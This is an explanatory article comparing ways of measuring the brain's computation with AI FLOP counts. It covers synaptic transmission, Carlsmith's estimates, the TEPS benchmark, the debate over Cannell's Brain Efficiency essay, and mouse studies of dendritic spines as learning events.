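# Measuring the brain's computation: learning events or total synaptic activity

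## What happens at a synapse and what AI operation counts measure

The human brain is a network of nerve cells, or neurons, that exchange brief electrical pulses across small junctions called synapses. People who compare the brain with artificial neural networks usually estimate how much it computes in operations per second. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2020) thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations per second would be enough to match the brain's performance on tasks, given the right software. Carlsmith also warned that neuroscience has no consensus on the matter.

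Any estimate of the brain's computation depends on which events in the brain count as computation. Synapses pass signals, change with experience and need constant repair, and counting every signal gives a very different figure from counting only the lasting changes. Following a single pulse from one neuron to the next shows why the choice is hard.

### From a spike to a voltage change

A neuron has a cell body, branching dendrites that receive signals, and a long axon that carries signals away. Pumps in its membrane keep sodium, potassium and other ions at different concentrations inside and outside the cell, and this difference produces a voltage across the membrane. When incoming signals push the voltage past a threshold, channels in the membrane open and ions flow in, producing a spike, in which the voltage jumps and falls back within about two milliseconds.

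The spike travels down the axon to its terminals, each of which faces another cell, usually one of its dendrites, across a narrow gap. At the terminal, the spike opens more channels, which let calcium in. The calcium can make small sacs fuse with the membrane and release a chemical transmitter into the gap, but often it doesn't. Carlsmith cites a textbook range of under 0.1 to over 0.9 for the chance of release at a single site. A synaptic event is the arrival of one spike at one synapse, whether or not any transmitter is released.

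*Synaptic transmission in supragranular layers of the human cortex* (Eichler, Kruse and colleagues, 2025) reviews what happens next, drawing on living slices of cortex surgically removed from patients. The main excitatory transmitter, glutamate, acts on two main kinds of receptor. AMPA receptors open quickly and let in a current that raises the receiving cell's voltage. NMDA receptors pass a slower, longer current, but magnesium blocks them unless the receiving cell is already active. Nearby support cells then clear the glutamate away.

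A single synapse has little effect on whether a neuron fires. In the computer models of human neurons that Eichler and colleagues summarise, a signal of about 13 millivolts at the synapse shrinks to about 0.3 millivolts by the time it reaches the cell body. The modelled cell has some 20,000 to 30,000 excitatory synapses and fires only when roughly 134 are active at once. About 20 active synapses can set off a local spike if they are on the same branch. Inhibitory synapses make firing less likely.

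How much one arriving spike tends to move the receiving neuron's voltage is the synapse's weight.

### How a synapse strengthens or weakens

Some changes in a synapse's weight fade within seconds. For example, a rapid run of spikes can boost the next release by leaving extra calcium in the terminal, or weaken it by using up the available sacs. Other changes last from minutes to years, and neuroscientists think these underlie learning and memory. They call a lasting increase long-term potentiation and a lasting decrease long-term depression.

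The classic form of potentiation depends on the NMDA receptor. If glutamate arrives while the receiving cell is active, the magnesium block lifts and calcium enters that cell. The calcium switches on enzymes, which can add or modify receptors, start local protein production and reshape the membrane. The next spike then has a larger effect. Other patterns of activity lead to depression. In rodent cortex, the order of spikes can determine which change occurs. A spike that arrives 10 milliseconds before the receiving cell fires typically strengthens the synapse, and the reverse order weakens it. Most of this evidence comes from animal tissue in a dish, and Carlsmith cites a warning that direct evidence for the timing rule in living brains is limited. But experiments on tissue from the human hippocampus, a region important for memory, have confirmed that human synapses undergo potentiation.

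A lasting change in a synapse does not necessarily record anything, however. Potentiation reinforces itself, because a stronger synapse helps the receiving cell to fire, and when the two cells fire together the synapse strengthens further. Homeostatic plasticity counteracts this by returning a neuron's activity to its usual range after a disturbance. It changes the same synaptic weights, partly through the same molecules. Finding that a synapse has grown stronger over several days is therefore not enough to show that the animal has learned something.

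A synaptic change is any change in a synapse's weight or existence, whatever its cause. A learning event is a lasting synaptic change that results from experience and alters later behaviour or thought. Upkeep is the work that keeps cells and synapses alive and stable, and it includes homeostatic plasticity, replacing proteins and pumping ions at rest.

### How many neurons and synapses, and how often they fire

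The usual estimate for the human brain is 86 billion neurons. *Eighty-six billion and counting* (Goriely, 2024) traced this figure to a 2009 study of four male brains and calculated that such a small sample can only place the average between 73 and 99 billion. A later study used the same method on five elderly women's brains and found a range of 61 to 73 billion. Nobody has explained the difference. This uncertainty hardly matters for comparing brains with computers, because the other quantities are much less certain.

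Most estimates of the number of synapses in the brain fall between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ (100 trillion to 1,000 trillion). These totals are calculated indirectly, as in AI Impacts' *Scale of the Human Brain*, a page from a research group that studies the future of AI. The page starts from about 20 billion neurons in the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, with 7,000 synapses each, which makes 1.4 × 10¹⁴. The neocortex takes up about 80% of the brain's volume but uses only about 44% of its energy. The whole brain therefore has about 1.3 times as many synapses as the neocortex if their number is proportional to volume, or about 2.3 times as many if it is proportional to energy use. This gives 1.8 to 3.2 × 10¹⁴, assuming that either volume or energy use is a roughly accurate proxy.

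Direct counts in small samples don't settle how many synapses there are. Eichler and colleagues describe a reconstruction of one cubic millimetre of human temporal cortex that found about 150 million synapses. *Volume electron microscopy reveals unique laminar synaptic characteristics* gives densities of 410 million per cubic millimetre in one cortical region and 490 million in another. *Multi-scale spiking network model of human cerebral cortex* assumes 660 million throughout. The regions and methods differ, but the densities vary more than fourfold, and so would any total calculated from them.

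Firing rates have the widest range of all. Wang, Ke and colleagues (2016) injected current into fast-firing inhibitory neurons in slices of human cortex and drove them to an average maximum of 338 spikes per second (*Firing Frequency Maxima of Fast-Spiking Neurons in Human, Monkey, and Mouse Neocortex*). Neurons in a living brain rarely come near that rate. Jourahmad, Mathura and colleagues (2026) recorded 357 neurons in 19 awake, resting epilepsy patients and found averages from 0.8 to 3 spikes per second, depending on the region (*Human neuronal firing varies with the frequency of local field potential oscillations*). The median was 2 spikes per second in 1,854 recordings from patients navigating a virtual environment (*MTL neurons phase-lock to human hippocampal theta*).

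Even those figures are probably too high for the brain as a whole, because electrodes cannot detect neurons that stay silent. *Logarithmically scaled, gamma distributed neuronal spiking* explains that the problem was worse in older recordings, when experimenters moved a single electrode through the cortex until they found a cell that fired vigorously. *Physical principles for scalable neural recording* reports that the granule cells of the cerebellum, which make up about half of the brain's neurons, fire spontaneously at only about 0.5 spikes per second.

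Carlsmith estimates an average of 0.1 to 1 spike per second, giving most weight to estimates of what the brain's energy supply can support. The patient recordings suggest that the top of that range is safer than the bottom. Even at the top, the average is less than a hundredth of the rate that Wang and colleagues reached, so an estimate that uses a near-maximum rate instead of the average will greatly overstate the number of synaptic events.

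### What a FLOP count measures

The basic unit of AI computation is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers. FLOP/s is the number of these per second. An artificial neural network consists largely of parameters, adjustable numbers that people often liken to synaptic weights. Training adjusts the parameters, and inference runs the finished model with them fixed, for example to answer a question. Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

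As a rule of thumb, inference takes about 2 FLOPs per parameter for each token, and training takes about 6. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), an influential study of how models improve with size, used both figures.

For example, a very small layer might take in three numbers and put out two, with one parameter for each pairing of an input with an output, so six parameters in all. In the forward pass, which computes the output, the layer multiplies each parameter by one input and adds the product to a running sum. That takes two FLOPs per parameter, one multiplication and one addition, or 12 FLOPs in total.

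Training adds a backward pass, which works out how each parameter contributed to the error in the model's answer. It has two jobs:

- It multiplies the error at the outputs by the parameters, to find how much of the error came through each input. Earlier layers need this result. Cost: another 12 FLOPs.
- It multiplies the error at each output by each input, to find which way each parameter should move, and adds the result to a running total. Cost: 12 more.

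The total is 36 FLOPs for six parameters, or 6 per parameter. *TESSERA v2* (2026), a paper on AI models for Earth observation, gives the same derivation for a layer of any size.

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) tested the rule on Llama 3.1 405B, a language model from Meta with 405 billion parameters. Multiplying 6 by the number of parameters and the number of training tokens gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, close to the 4.06 × 10²⁵ from a detailed calculation. Most of what the rule omits is attention, the step in which a model relates tokens to one another. *Performance Foundations of Parallel &amp; Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) notes that part of this step involves no parameters, and that the number of operations in that part grows with the length of the text. For models that use only a fraction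 of their parameters for any one token, only the parameters in use count.

None of these FLOPs is a change to a parameter. The backward pass calculates which direction to change each parameter, and the system pools those directions over a large batch of text before changing any parameters. In the standard setup of Kaplan and colleagues, a batch held 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens, or about half a million tokens, and training ran for 250,000 updates. By the rule of 6, each parameter took part in about 3 million FLOPs for every time it changed. Counting operations and counting changes are both correct ways to describe the same training run, but the results differ by a factor of millions.

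Even operation counts depend on which operations one chooses to include. The training method in *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) repeats the forward pass before each backward pass, so the hardware performs about 8 FLOPs per parameter per token instead of 6. The model learns nothing extra from the repeat, so the added operations belong in a count of what the hardware did but not in a count of what the learning required.

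### Separate records in a machine, shared machinery in a synapse

An engineer can at least make that choice using records. Forward passes, backward passes and parameter updates are separate steps in a program, and the software can log each of them. Anyone can check the size of the file that stores the finished parameters. The FLOP count excludes upkeep, such as cooling the chips.

Synapses have no such separation. Eichler and colleagues call it a defining feature of synapses that they "collocate" transmission and storage. For example, the current through the NMDA receptor forms part of the signal and also brings in the calcium that can start a lasting change. The ion pumps that maintain the resting voltage also restore the ion balance after each spike. And the brain has no finished version that runs with fixed weights, so every synaptic event in ordinary life is potentially part of both inference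 and training.

Carlsmith handles this by estimating separate budgets for ordinary signalling, learning and other kinds of signal, then adding them together. This is a reasonable way to estimate how large a computer would be sufficient. But Carlsmith concedes that the categories plausibly overlap, since much ordinary signalling may support learning. Adding the budgets also doesn't settle which one to compare with an AI training run.

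There are four main candidates for what to count:

- Every synaptic event, so that each arrival of a spike at a synapse adds to the total, whether or not anything lasting follows.
- Learning events alone, which leaves out all signalling that changes nothing and all synaptic change that is only upkeep.
- The hidden updating behind learning, meaning the chemical steps inside a synapse that help decide whether and how its weight will change.
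- Stored information, measured in bits that the brain has actually learned and can use, however many events it took to put them there.

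## The case for counting every synaptic event

A driver who brakes at a red light has probably learned nothing by the time the car stops. The braking still depended on spikes crossing synapses, from the eye through the cortex and down to the neurons that control the leg. People who count every synaptic event consider this typical. They think the brain produces behaviour by passing signals, so every signal is part of its computation, whether or not it causes a lasting change.

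Carlsmith argues that a process inside a neuron can affect a person's behaviour only if it changes the signals the neuron sends to other cells. A computer model that reproduced those signals would therefore reproduce the neuron's part in the behaviour, even if it left out most of the chemistry inside the cell. The computation needed for learning has to be estimated separately, but many tasks end before the slower kinds of synaptic change can take effect.

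### Carlsmith's calculation

Carlsmith estimates the cost of passing signals in three steps:

- The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses.
- Each synapse receives an average of 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, which makes 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ synaptic events per second.
- Each event takes 1 to 100 FLOPs to model, which makes 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

The result spans a factor of 10,000. The number of synapses and the firing rate contribute a factor of 10 each, and better measurements could narrow both. The remaining factor of 100 comes from the number of FLOPs assigned to each synaptic event. No microscope or electrode can measure that number directly, because it depends on how much detail a model has to include.

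The low estimate of one FLOP per synaptic event treats the event as a single addition. Suppose a neuron's voltage is −70 millivolts and a spike arrives at a synapse whose weight is 0.3 millivolts. The model adds the two and stores −69.7. An artificial network would need two operations, because it multiplies each input by a weight before adding. The model can skip the multiplication because a spike either arrives or doesn't, so the input is always one or zero. Inputs in an artificial network are more like firing rates than single spikes. Since a neuron needs several spikes to convey a rate, Carlsmith thinks that even the comparison with artificial networks suggests less than two FLOPs per spike.

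The addition doesn't need to be very precise. A standard FLOP uses 32 bits for each number. Carlsmith cites an estimate of 6 to 7 bits for a neuron's voltage, enough to distinguish about 100 levels, and estimates for synaptic weights that range from about 5 bits to 1 bit or less. He guesses that 8 bits would be adequate. Precision matters for comparisons with hardware because many AI chips can do far more 8-bit operations per second than 32-bit ones.

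The high estimate of 100 FLOPs per synaptic event includes details that a single addition leaves out. The current at a synapse rises and fades over some milliseconds, and its shape can affect whether two inputs combine to make the neuron fire. In a 2010 estimate, Sarpeshkar allowed 40 FLOPs per event for this time course alone. Carlsmith rounds up to leave room for other complications, though two of the experts he consulted thought modellers could summarise the time course with little computation or ignore it.

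### The cost of deciding when to fire

Adding up the inputs doesn't determine whether the neuron fires, and Carlsmith estimates the computation for that decision separately. The two amounts are roughly equal because, although the brain has thousands of synapses for every neuron, the calculation counts a synapse only when a spike arrives, about once a second or less, whereas most models update each neuron every millisecond or so.

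The compute required then depends on the neuron model. The simplest unit commonly used in AI outputs its total input if that is positive and zero otherwise, which takes about one FLOP. Running it every 10 milliseconds for 10¹¹ neurons takes 10¹³ FLOP/s. A model by Izhikevich that reproduces many known firing patterns takes 13 FLOPs per millisecond, or about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the whole brain. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, which uses differential equations to describe the flow of ions through the membrane, takes 120 FLOPs per tenth of a millisecond, or about 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith uses a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s and suspects that the top of the range is more than enough.

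These figures assume that the model updates every neuron at every step, even neurons that are not about to fire. Sarpeshkar instead counted 1,200 FLOPs per spike, the number needed to simulate one millisecond with the Hodgkin-Huxley model. If each neuron spiked once per second, the whole brain would then need about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for firing decisions, a thousandth of what the same model requires when it runs continuously.

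Dendrites are the biggest source of doubt, because synapses on the same branch can set off a local spike, so a neuron does more than add up its inputs. Carlsmith gives an example in which this might add little computation. A neuron has 1,000 inputs, each addition takes 1 FLOP, and each decision about whether to fire takes 10. Without branches, the neuron needs 1,000 additions and one decision, or 1,010 FLOPs. If ten branches each add up 100 inputs and make a decision, and the cell body then combines the ten results, the total is 1,120 FLOPs, only 11% more. However, the example counts every input at every step. If the model instead adds inputs only when spikes arrive, but has to compute 100 or 1,000 branch decisions every millisecond, the branches could multiply the total by a similar factor.

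Some evidence also supports a much higher estimate. In 2020 Beniaguev and colleagues trained an artificial network to predict the output of a detailed simulation of one cortical neuron, and they needed seven layers. By Carlsmith's calculation, that network uses about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, which comes to 2 × 10²¹ for a whole brain. When the researchers removed the slow NMDA currents from the simulation, a network with one hidden layer was enough. Carlsmith treats this as a sign of possible hidden complexity but not as strong evidence by itself, partly because the researchers thought a smaller network might work. If the high estimate is right, most of the brain's computation happens inside neurons, and the number of synaptic events is a poor measure of it.

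Carlsmith's overall median for a model of this general kind is about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. He compares the question to asking how many bricks would be enough to replace a steel bridge, which one can answer without claiming that the steel is "equivalent" to some number of bricks, or that nobody could build the bridge with fewer. The budgets for synapses and for firing decisions cover the same range, but that shouldn't add much confidence, because Carlsmith says he didn't derive them independently. He started from one FLOP per event and checked what a margin of 10 to 100 times that would cover.

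### Why older estimates came out higher

Most earlier estimates multiply the same quantities. The table lists five that Carlsmith collected, by Merkle (1989), Bostrom (1998), Kurzweil (1999), Sarpeshkar (2010) and Tegmark (2017). The last column shows each estimate recalculated with an average of one spike per second.

| Estimate | Synapses | Events per synapse per second | Price of an event | Total per second | Total at 1 spike per second |
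|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merkle | 10¹⁵ | 10 | 1 operation | 10¹⁶ | 10¹⁵ |
| Bostrom | 5 × 10¹⁴ | 100 | 5 bits | 2.5 × 10¹⁷ | 2.5 × 10¹⁵ |
| Kurzweil | 10¹⁴ | 200 | 1 calculation | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 10¹⁴ |
| Sarpeshkar | 2.4 × 10¹⁴ | 5 | 50 FLOPs | 6 × 10¹⁶ | 1.2 × 10¹⁶ |
| Tegmark | 10¹⁵ | 1 | 1 FLOP | 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁵ |

The units differ, so the totals are only roughly comparable. Still, Bostrom's and Kurzweil's figures are so high because they assumed 100 and 200 events per second, while the recordings from resting patients averaged 0.8 to 3 spikes per second. Carlsmith thinks an average of 10 is possible but unlikely and 100 is too high, partly because Lennie's work suggests the brain's energy supply couldn't support it.

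The five estimates also all assign a fixed amount of computation to each synaptic event, so they aren't five independent pieces of evidence. If that method is mistaken, all five are wrong.

### Counting messages instead of arithmetic

AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* estimates the brain's performance in traversed edges per second (TEPS) instead of assigning a number of FLOPs to each event. TEPS comes from a supercomputer benchmark that times a machine as it searches a very large random network by following links from point to point. The score is the number of links it follows per second. A machine with fast processors can still score badly, because most of the job is fetching data from scattered places in memory.

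Neurons and synapses form a network, and a synaptic event is roughly one link followed once, so the brain's TEPS can be estimated even though a brain can't run the benchmark. AI Impacts multiplies 1.8 to 3.2 × 10¹⁴ synapses by 0.1 to 2 spikes per second and gets 0.18 to 6.4 × 10¹⁴ TEPS. In 2014 the top machine on the benchmark reached 2.3 × 10¹³ TEPS, just above the bottom of that range.

The main reason to count every synaptic event is that communication is easier to estimate than computation. Spikes seem to carry most of the brain's long-distance messages, but nobody knows how many operations the brain performs on them. AI Impacts also suspects that the brain is limited more by moving information than by arithmetic, as large computers often are.

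The comparison still depends on several assumptions. A spike may convey more than a followed link because its exact timing can carry information. AI Impacts expects this to matter little, since doubling the number of moments at which a neuron could fire adds only one bit to the message. The brain's network also has more links, with 3,600 to 6,400 per neuron compared with about 32 per point in the benchmark.

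Both calculations, including Carlsmith's, also assume that the average firing rate of neurons equals the average rate at synapses. If one neuron has 1,000 synapses and fires 0.1 times per second, and another has 10,000 and fires once per second, the average neuron fires 0.55 times per second, but the average synapse receives 0.92 spikes per second. Both calculations therefore undercount events if neurons that fire more often tend to have more synapses, and overcount them if those neurons tend to have fewer.

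AI Impacts describes TEPS as a relatively independent check on estimates of the brain's computation. It is less independent of Carlsmith's estimate, because both start by multiplying the number of synapses by firing rates, so an error in either number would affect both results. Unlike Carlsmith's estimate, TEPS stops there and compares the result with a different property of computers.

Converting the result back into FLOPs again raises the question of how many FLOPs to count for each link. *Brain performance in FLOPS*, a companion page from AI Impacts, used the ratio between the two measures in eight supercomputers, roughly 500 FLOPs per link. This gives the brain 0.9 to 33.7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. The low end is nine times Carlsmith's median, and the high end is about three times the top of his range. AI Impacts hadn't investigated whether the ratio holds for brains, and there is good reason to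 doubt it. Supporters of the benchmark promoted it because they thought supercomputers had become far better at arithmetic than at moving data, and the conversion assumes that the brain has the same imbalance.

### Synapses that receive no spike

All these totals assume that a synapse needs no computation while no spike is arriving, which Carlsmith calls the "sparse FLOPs assumption". At 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, a synapse receives nothing in at least 999 of every 1,000 milliseconds. A simulation that updated every synapse every millisecond would make 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ updates per second, compared with 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ synaptic events. Even at one FLOP per update, its lowest total would be at the top of Carlsmith's range.

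The assumption is reasonable for plain signalling, because when no spike arrives the model has no input to add to the receiving cell. Silence can be informative, for example when a neuron that usually fires suddenly stops, but its effect appears in the voltage of the receiving cells, which the budget for firing decisions already covers. Some simulations work this way. Carlsmith describes a large one from 2009 that updated neurons at every time step but synapses only when a spike arrived.

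It is less secure for synapses whose internal state keeps changing between spikes, as some models of learning propose, because a simulation has to track that state or calculate it afterwards. Electrical synapses are another exception. They pass current directly from one cell to another, without transmitter and without needing a spike, and one expert suggested to Carlsmith that a model should update them at every step. With millisecond steps, they would have to be about 1,000 times rarer than ordinary synapses to avoid dominating the total computation. They seem to be much rarer, but Carlsmith gives no count.

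Unlike brain estimates that ignore idle synapses, AI operation counts usually include multiplications by zero. The rule of two FLOPs per parameter per token counts every parameter in use, even when its input is zero. Some chip designers try to skip those multiplications, and Carlsmith regards the waste as an engineering problem. Until they succeed, a comparison that leaves out idle synapses but includes multiplications by zero will make the brain's computation look smaller than one that treats both alike.

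### Spikes that release no transmitter

A spike can also arrive at a synapse and have no effect, because the synapse often releases no transmitter. Carlsmith's formula counts it anyway. If the average chance of release were one in four, 10¹⁴ arriving spikes per second would produce only 2.5 × 10¹³ successful transmissions, and one could argue that only those should count.

For a computer model, though, spike arrivals are still the natural unit to count. Suppose a synapse releases transmitter for a quarter of the spikes that reach it, adding 2 millivolts each time. The model can draw a random number at each arrival to decide whether to add the 2 millivolts, or it can always add the average, 0.5 millivolts. Either way, it has to compute something each time a spike arrives. Paul Christiano, who advised Carlsmith on the project, expected the random draw to take little computation. Erik De Schutter,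 one of the neuroscientists Carlsmith interviewed, thought it an open question whether the brain uses the randomness in more complicated ways.

A study by Schug, Benzing and Steger (2021), *Presynaptic stochasticity improves energy efficiency and helps alleviate the stability-plasticity dilemma*, suggests one way failures could be useful. They trained artificial networks to recognise handwritten digits and gave each connection its own probability of transmitting. That probability rose when learning required a large change to the connection and fell when it didn't. After training, a few connections transmitted reliably and most rarely transmitted. The networks performed much better when they removed the unreliable connections first than when they removed connections at random.

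The trained networks also extracted more relevant information for a given amount of energy than networks whose connections never failed. Failure alone didn't produce this benefit. When Schug and colleagues gave every connection the trained networks' average probability of transmitting, the network needed more energy than one with no failures.

This is a model, and its measure of energy was only the average strength of the connections. But if real synapses work similarly, most of the arriving spikes we count would be at synapses that matter little to the task, and the brain would have learned to ignore much of that input.

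Counting releases also has problems, because releases do not match spikes one to one. *Synaptic Information Transmission in a Two-State Model of Short-Term Facilitation* notes that a synapse may release transmitter tens of milliseconds after a spike, or with no spike at all. One spike can also cause release at several sites within the same synapse, so the total would include some spikes more than once.

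Releases are the better unit for estimating energy use. Failures may conserve a synapse's resources, as *Local Design Principles at Hippocampal Synapses Revealed by an Energy-Information Trade-Off* points out, and the receiving cell uses much more energy on a successful transmission than the sending cell does. Leaving out the receiving cell's energy use can reverse the conclusion about which synapses are more efficient. According to *Effects of Metabolic Energy on Synaptic Transmission and Dendritic Integration*, Lu and colleagues found that reliable synapses were more efficient, but counted only the sending side's energy use. Other work that considers the whole synapse favours a low chance of release.

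### The dispute over Cannell's figure

The fullest argument about whether synaptic events count as computation took place online, over Jacob Cannell's essay *Brain Efficiency*. Cannell argued that the brain is close to the physical limits of energy efficiency for a computer of its kind. To show this, he estimated how much the brain computes, assuming that each synapse handles about one event every two seconds and that each event does the work of one multiplication, or at most a handful of operations. This gave 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ low-precision operations per second, and in the later debate he put the brain's capacity at very roughly 10¹⁵.

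Cannell counts a multiplication where Carlsmith, in his simplest model, counts an addition. He argues that spike timing can encode a range of values, which the synapse then decodes and multiplies by its weight. The post *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* invited people to test his claims, and critics raised several objections.

A single synaptic transmission involves thousands of transmitter molecules and even more ions, which the cells must then pump back. One critic found it hard to believe that such a redundant process could be anywhere near the limit of efficiency. Cannell answered that the redundancy makes the signal more precise. When a signal consists of many particles that each move at random, the relative noise shrinks only with the square root of their number, so distinguishing 256 levels (8 bits) takes roughly 256 × 256, or about 65,000, particles. Cannell's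 own estimate was about 100,000, close to the number of ions that he says cross the membrane in a typical transmission.

This is a good answer for synapses that achieve 8 bits, but Cannell acknowledges that most are considerably less precise, and some may store only a single bit. And while the answer explains why one event might need many particles, it doesn't show that the brain needs so many events.

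Critics argued that some of the 10¹⁵ operations may be noise, or copies of work that other neurons also do. Engineers can often remove many of the connections in an artificial network without changing its behaviour much, and the same may be true of the brain. One critic compared the brain to a box of gas, which nobody would say performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s just because simulating it might take that much computation.

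Cannell replied that capacity and utilisation are separate questions. A student's badly written program may waste most of a chip's computing power, but people still describe the chip by the number of operations it can do. He argued that the number of synaptic operations likewise describes the brain's hardware, while how well the brain uses them depends on its software.

That reply shows that waste alone is no reason to lower a capacity figure. But the comparison with a chip has two weaknesses. A chip's rating means that a user can supply any suitable numbers and get that many correct results per second. Nobody can use a brain like that, so Cannell's figure rests on the assumption that a synaptic event is equivalent to about one multiplication. The figure also uses the average rate of synaptic activity, whereas a chip's rating is its peak. The average may be close to the maximum that the brain's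 energy supply can sustain, but that needs a separate argument.

The critics established that counting synaptic events can't determine how much computation thinking requires. Carlsmith reaches the same conclusion by applying this method to a computer chip. Nvidia's V100, an AI chip, has about 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors and runs at about 10⁹ cycles per second. Someone who didn't understand the chip might count one FLOP per transistor per cycle and get 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. The true figure is about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so the estimate would be 200,000 times too high.

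It is unclear whether synapses are more like the chip's transistors or its arithmetic units. Carlsmith cites evidence that the activity of thousands of neighbouring neurons may vary along only about ten independent dimensions, which suggests a lot of duplication. But the critics didn't show how much of the 10¹⁵ is dispensable. The gas comparison doesn't settle the question either, because synapses, unlike gas particles, have weights that experience has adjusted and that affect what the person does.

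## The case for counting only learning events

A woman who learned to ride a bicycle at seven can usually still ride at forty. Each spike that crossed her synapses during the first lessons was over in milliseconds, but she kept the lasting changes in her brain. To measure what it took to acquire the ability, it is therefore natural to count how often experience left such a change.

A count of every synaptic event can't distinguish learning from repetition. When a woman cycles to work for the thousandth time, her neurons still pass an enormous number of signals, but the ride doesn't make her a better cyclist. A count of learning events would be high for her cycling lessons and low for this commute.

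There is also direct evidence that animals need these changes to keep a skill. *Miniaturized Technologies for Enhancement of Motor Plasticity* describes a 2015 experiment by Hayashi-Takagi and colleagues on mice that had learned to run on a rotating rod. Most excitatory synapses in the cortex sit on dendritic spines, small bumps on the receiving cell's dendrites. Learning enlarges some spines and adds new ones. The researchers targeted a light-sensitive protein to those spines, then used blue light to shrink or eliminate them. The mice forgot the skill and soon fell off the rod. So the mice needed those changes, though they may have needed others as well.

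### What to count as one event

A learning event has to be lasting, come from experience and alter later behaviour or thought. No single measurement can check all of that, so researchers count things that are easier to observe:

- One potentiated synapse, meaning one that experience has strengthened. This is closest to the definition, but someone has to decide how large an increase counts, and weakened synapses need a separate count.
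- One dendritic spine gained or lost. A microscope can show this in a living animal, but the count leaves out every spine that stays in place and changes in strength.
- One remembered episode. People usually describe their own learning this way, but a single episode changes many synapses.

Even counting spines may not give the number of separate events. *Advances in two-photon imaging for monitoring neural activity in behaving mice* (2025) reports that about a third of the new spines in early learning appear in clusters, mostly pairs of neighbours. If one cause produced both spines in a pair, it's unclear whether to count them as one event or two.

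The usual counts also miss some learning. *Learning reorganizes dendritic and stabilizes axon initial segment inhibitory synapses* (2026) tracked inhibitory synapses in the mouse hippocampus for two weeks. Fear training rearranged those on the dendrites and stabilised those at the start of the axon. How mice store a memory may also depend on their age. *Aging-independent decrease of complex multi-spine boutons in hippocampal area CA1* (Martinez-Serra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes the group's earlier evidence that young mice remember a frightening place by strengthening synapses in one part of the hippocampus. Old mice remembered equally well, but apparently by attracting additional inputs onto their spines. Counting only strengthened synapses in that region would miss the old mice's learning.

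### How experience changes a synapse

*Assemblies, synapse clustering, and network topology interact with plasticity* (2025) describes the hypothesis that a large, brief surge of calcium through NMDA receptors strengthens a synapse, while a moderate amount over a longer period weakens it.

Producing potentiation in the laboratory can take a lot of signalling. Carlsmith notes that an early demonstration by Bliss and Lømo in 1973 used trains of stimulation lasting 3 to 15 seconds. The timing rule for single spikes also usually requires many repetitions, and it only links spikes within some tens of milliseconds of each other. These conditions are a poor match for ordinary life, where people and animals learn from events that happen once and unfold over seconds.

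Behavioural-timescale plasticity is a better match. Neuroscientists found it in the mouse hippocampus, where many neurons fire only when the animal is in a particular place. Strong input sometimes sets off a plateau potential, a rise in dendrite voltage that lasts much longer than a spike. Synapses active within a few seconds before or after the plateau can grow stronger. A single plateau is sometimes enough to make the neuron fire at the same spot on the mouse's next lap. The number of synaptic events behind each learning event is therefore not fixed.

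Gobbo, Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct spatial distribution of potentiated dendritic spines*, detected potentiation at single synapses with a fluorescent protein controlled by sequences from Arc, a gene that neurons switch on when they are active. These sequences restrict production of the protein to spines undergoing potentiation. In cultured neurons, a drug that blocks NMDA receptors reduced the share of glowing spines, and mild stimulation increased it. Without the Arc sequences, nearly every spine glowed regardless of treatment.

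Gobbo and colleagues then put mice in a box for three minutes, gave them a two-second foot shock and took them out 30 seconds later. Ninety minutes afterwards, these mice had more glowing spines in two layers of the hippocampus than mice kept in their home cages. In a layer between them, the increase became clear only after 24 hours. An episode of less than four minutes had changed many synapses, some of them apparently up to a day later.

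The next day, some of the mice went back into the same box. In the layer where potentiation had come late, the neurons that became active had a larger share of glowing spines than those that stayed quiet. The pattern reversed in mice that went into a different box. This links the strengthened synapses to later recall, but it doesn't quite show that they were learning events. Gobbo and colleagues didn't test how long the spines stayed strong, or whether mice with more of them remembered the shock better. The groups were also small, at two to four mice each.

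### Spines that come and go in the motor cortex

Some of the best evidence for counting learning events comes from Yang, Pan and Gan (2009), in *Stably maintained dendritic spines are associated with lifelong memories*. They imaged the same dendrites with a laser microscope, through the skulls of living mice, before and after the mice learned to stay on an accelerating rotating rod. Two days of training increased the formation of new spines in the part of the motor cortex that controls the forelimbs, by an amount equal to about 5 to 7% of all spines there.

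Exercise alone did not have this effect. Mice that ran similar distances on a slowly turning rod grew no more spines than mice that did not run. Two further days of the same training did not increase spine formation either, but learning to run backwards did. All the running mice must have produced many synaptic events, but only the ones learning something new grew extra spines.

More than three quarters of the new spines disappeared within two weeks. Each mouse's performance correlated closely with the number of spines that had formed in the first two days and were still there on day 7 (a correlation of 0.93), but not with the total number of new spines by day 7 (−0.13). Losing old spines also seemed to matter. After a week or more of training, young mice had lost more of their existing spines than untrained mice had, and the trained mice that had lost the most performed best.

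Yang and colleagues also estimated how many new spines a mouse keeps for life. In the motor cortex, 2 of 42 new spines lasted three months, and in a region that processes touch, 2 of 50 lasted five months. These samples are too small to support a firm estimate, so the researchers fitted a curve to the way new spines accumulate over time. They concluded that about 0.8% of new spines have an average lifetime longer than the mouse's. They calculated that the new spines that form over two days of learning and last until the mouse dies make up about 0.04% of all its spines, or about 2 million in the cortex. So the count falls by a factor of more than 100 if "lasting" means for life instead of for two days.

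The share of new spines that stabilise differs between experiments. *Dendritic Spine Plasticity* (2020) describes how Xu and colleagues trained mice to reach for food through a narrow gap. About half of the new spines stabilised over eight days. With longer training, the mice also lost more old spines, until the total density was the same as in untrained mice. A researcher who counted spines only at the beginning and the end would have found no change.

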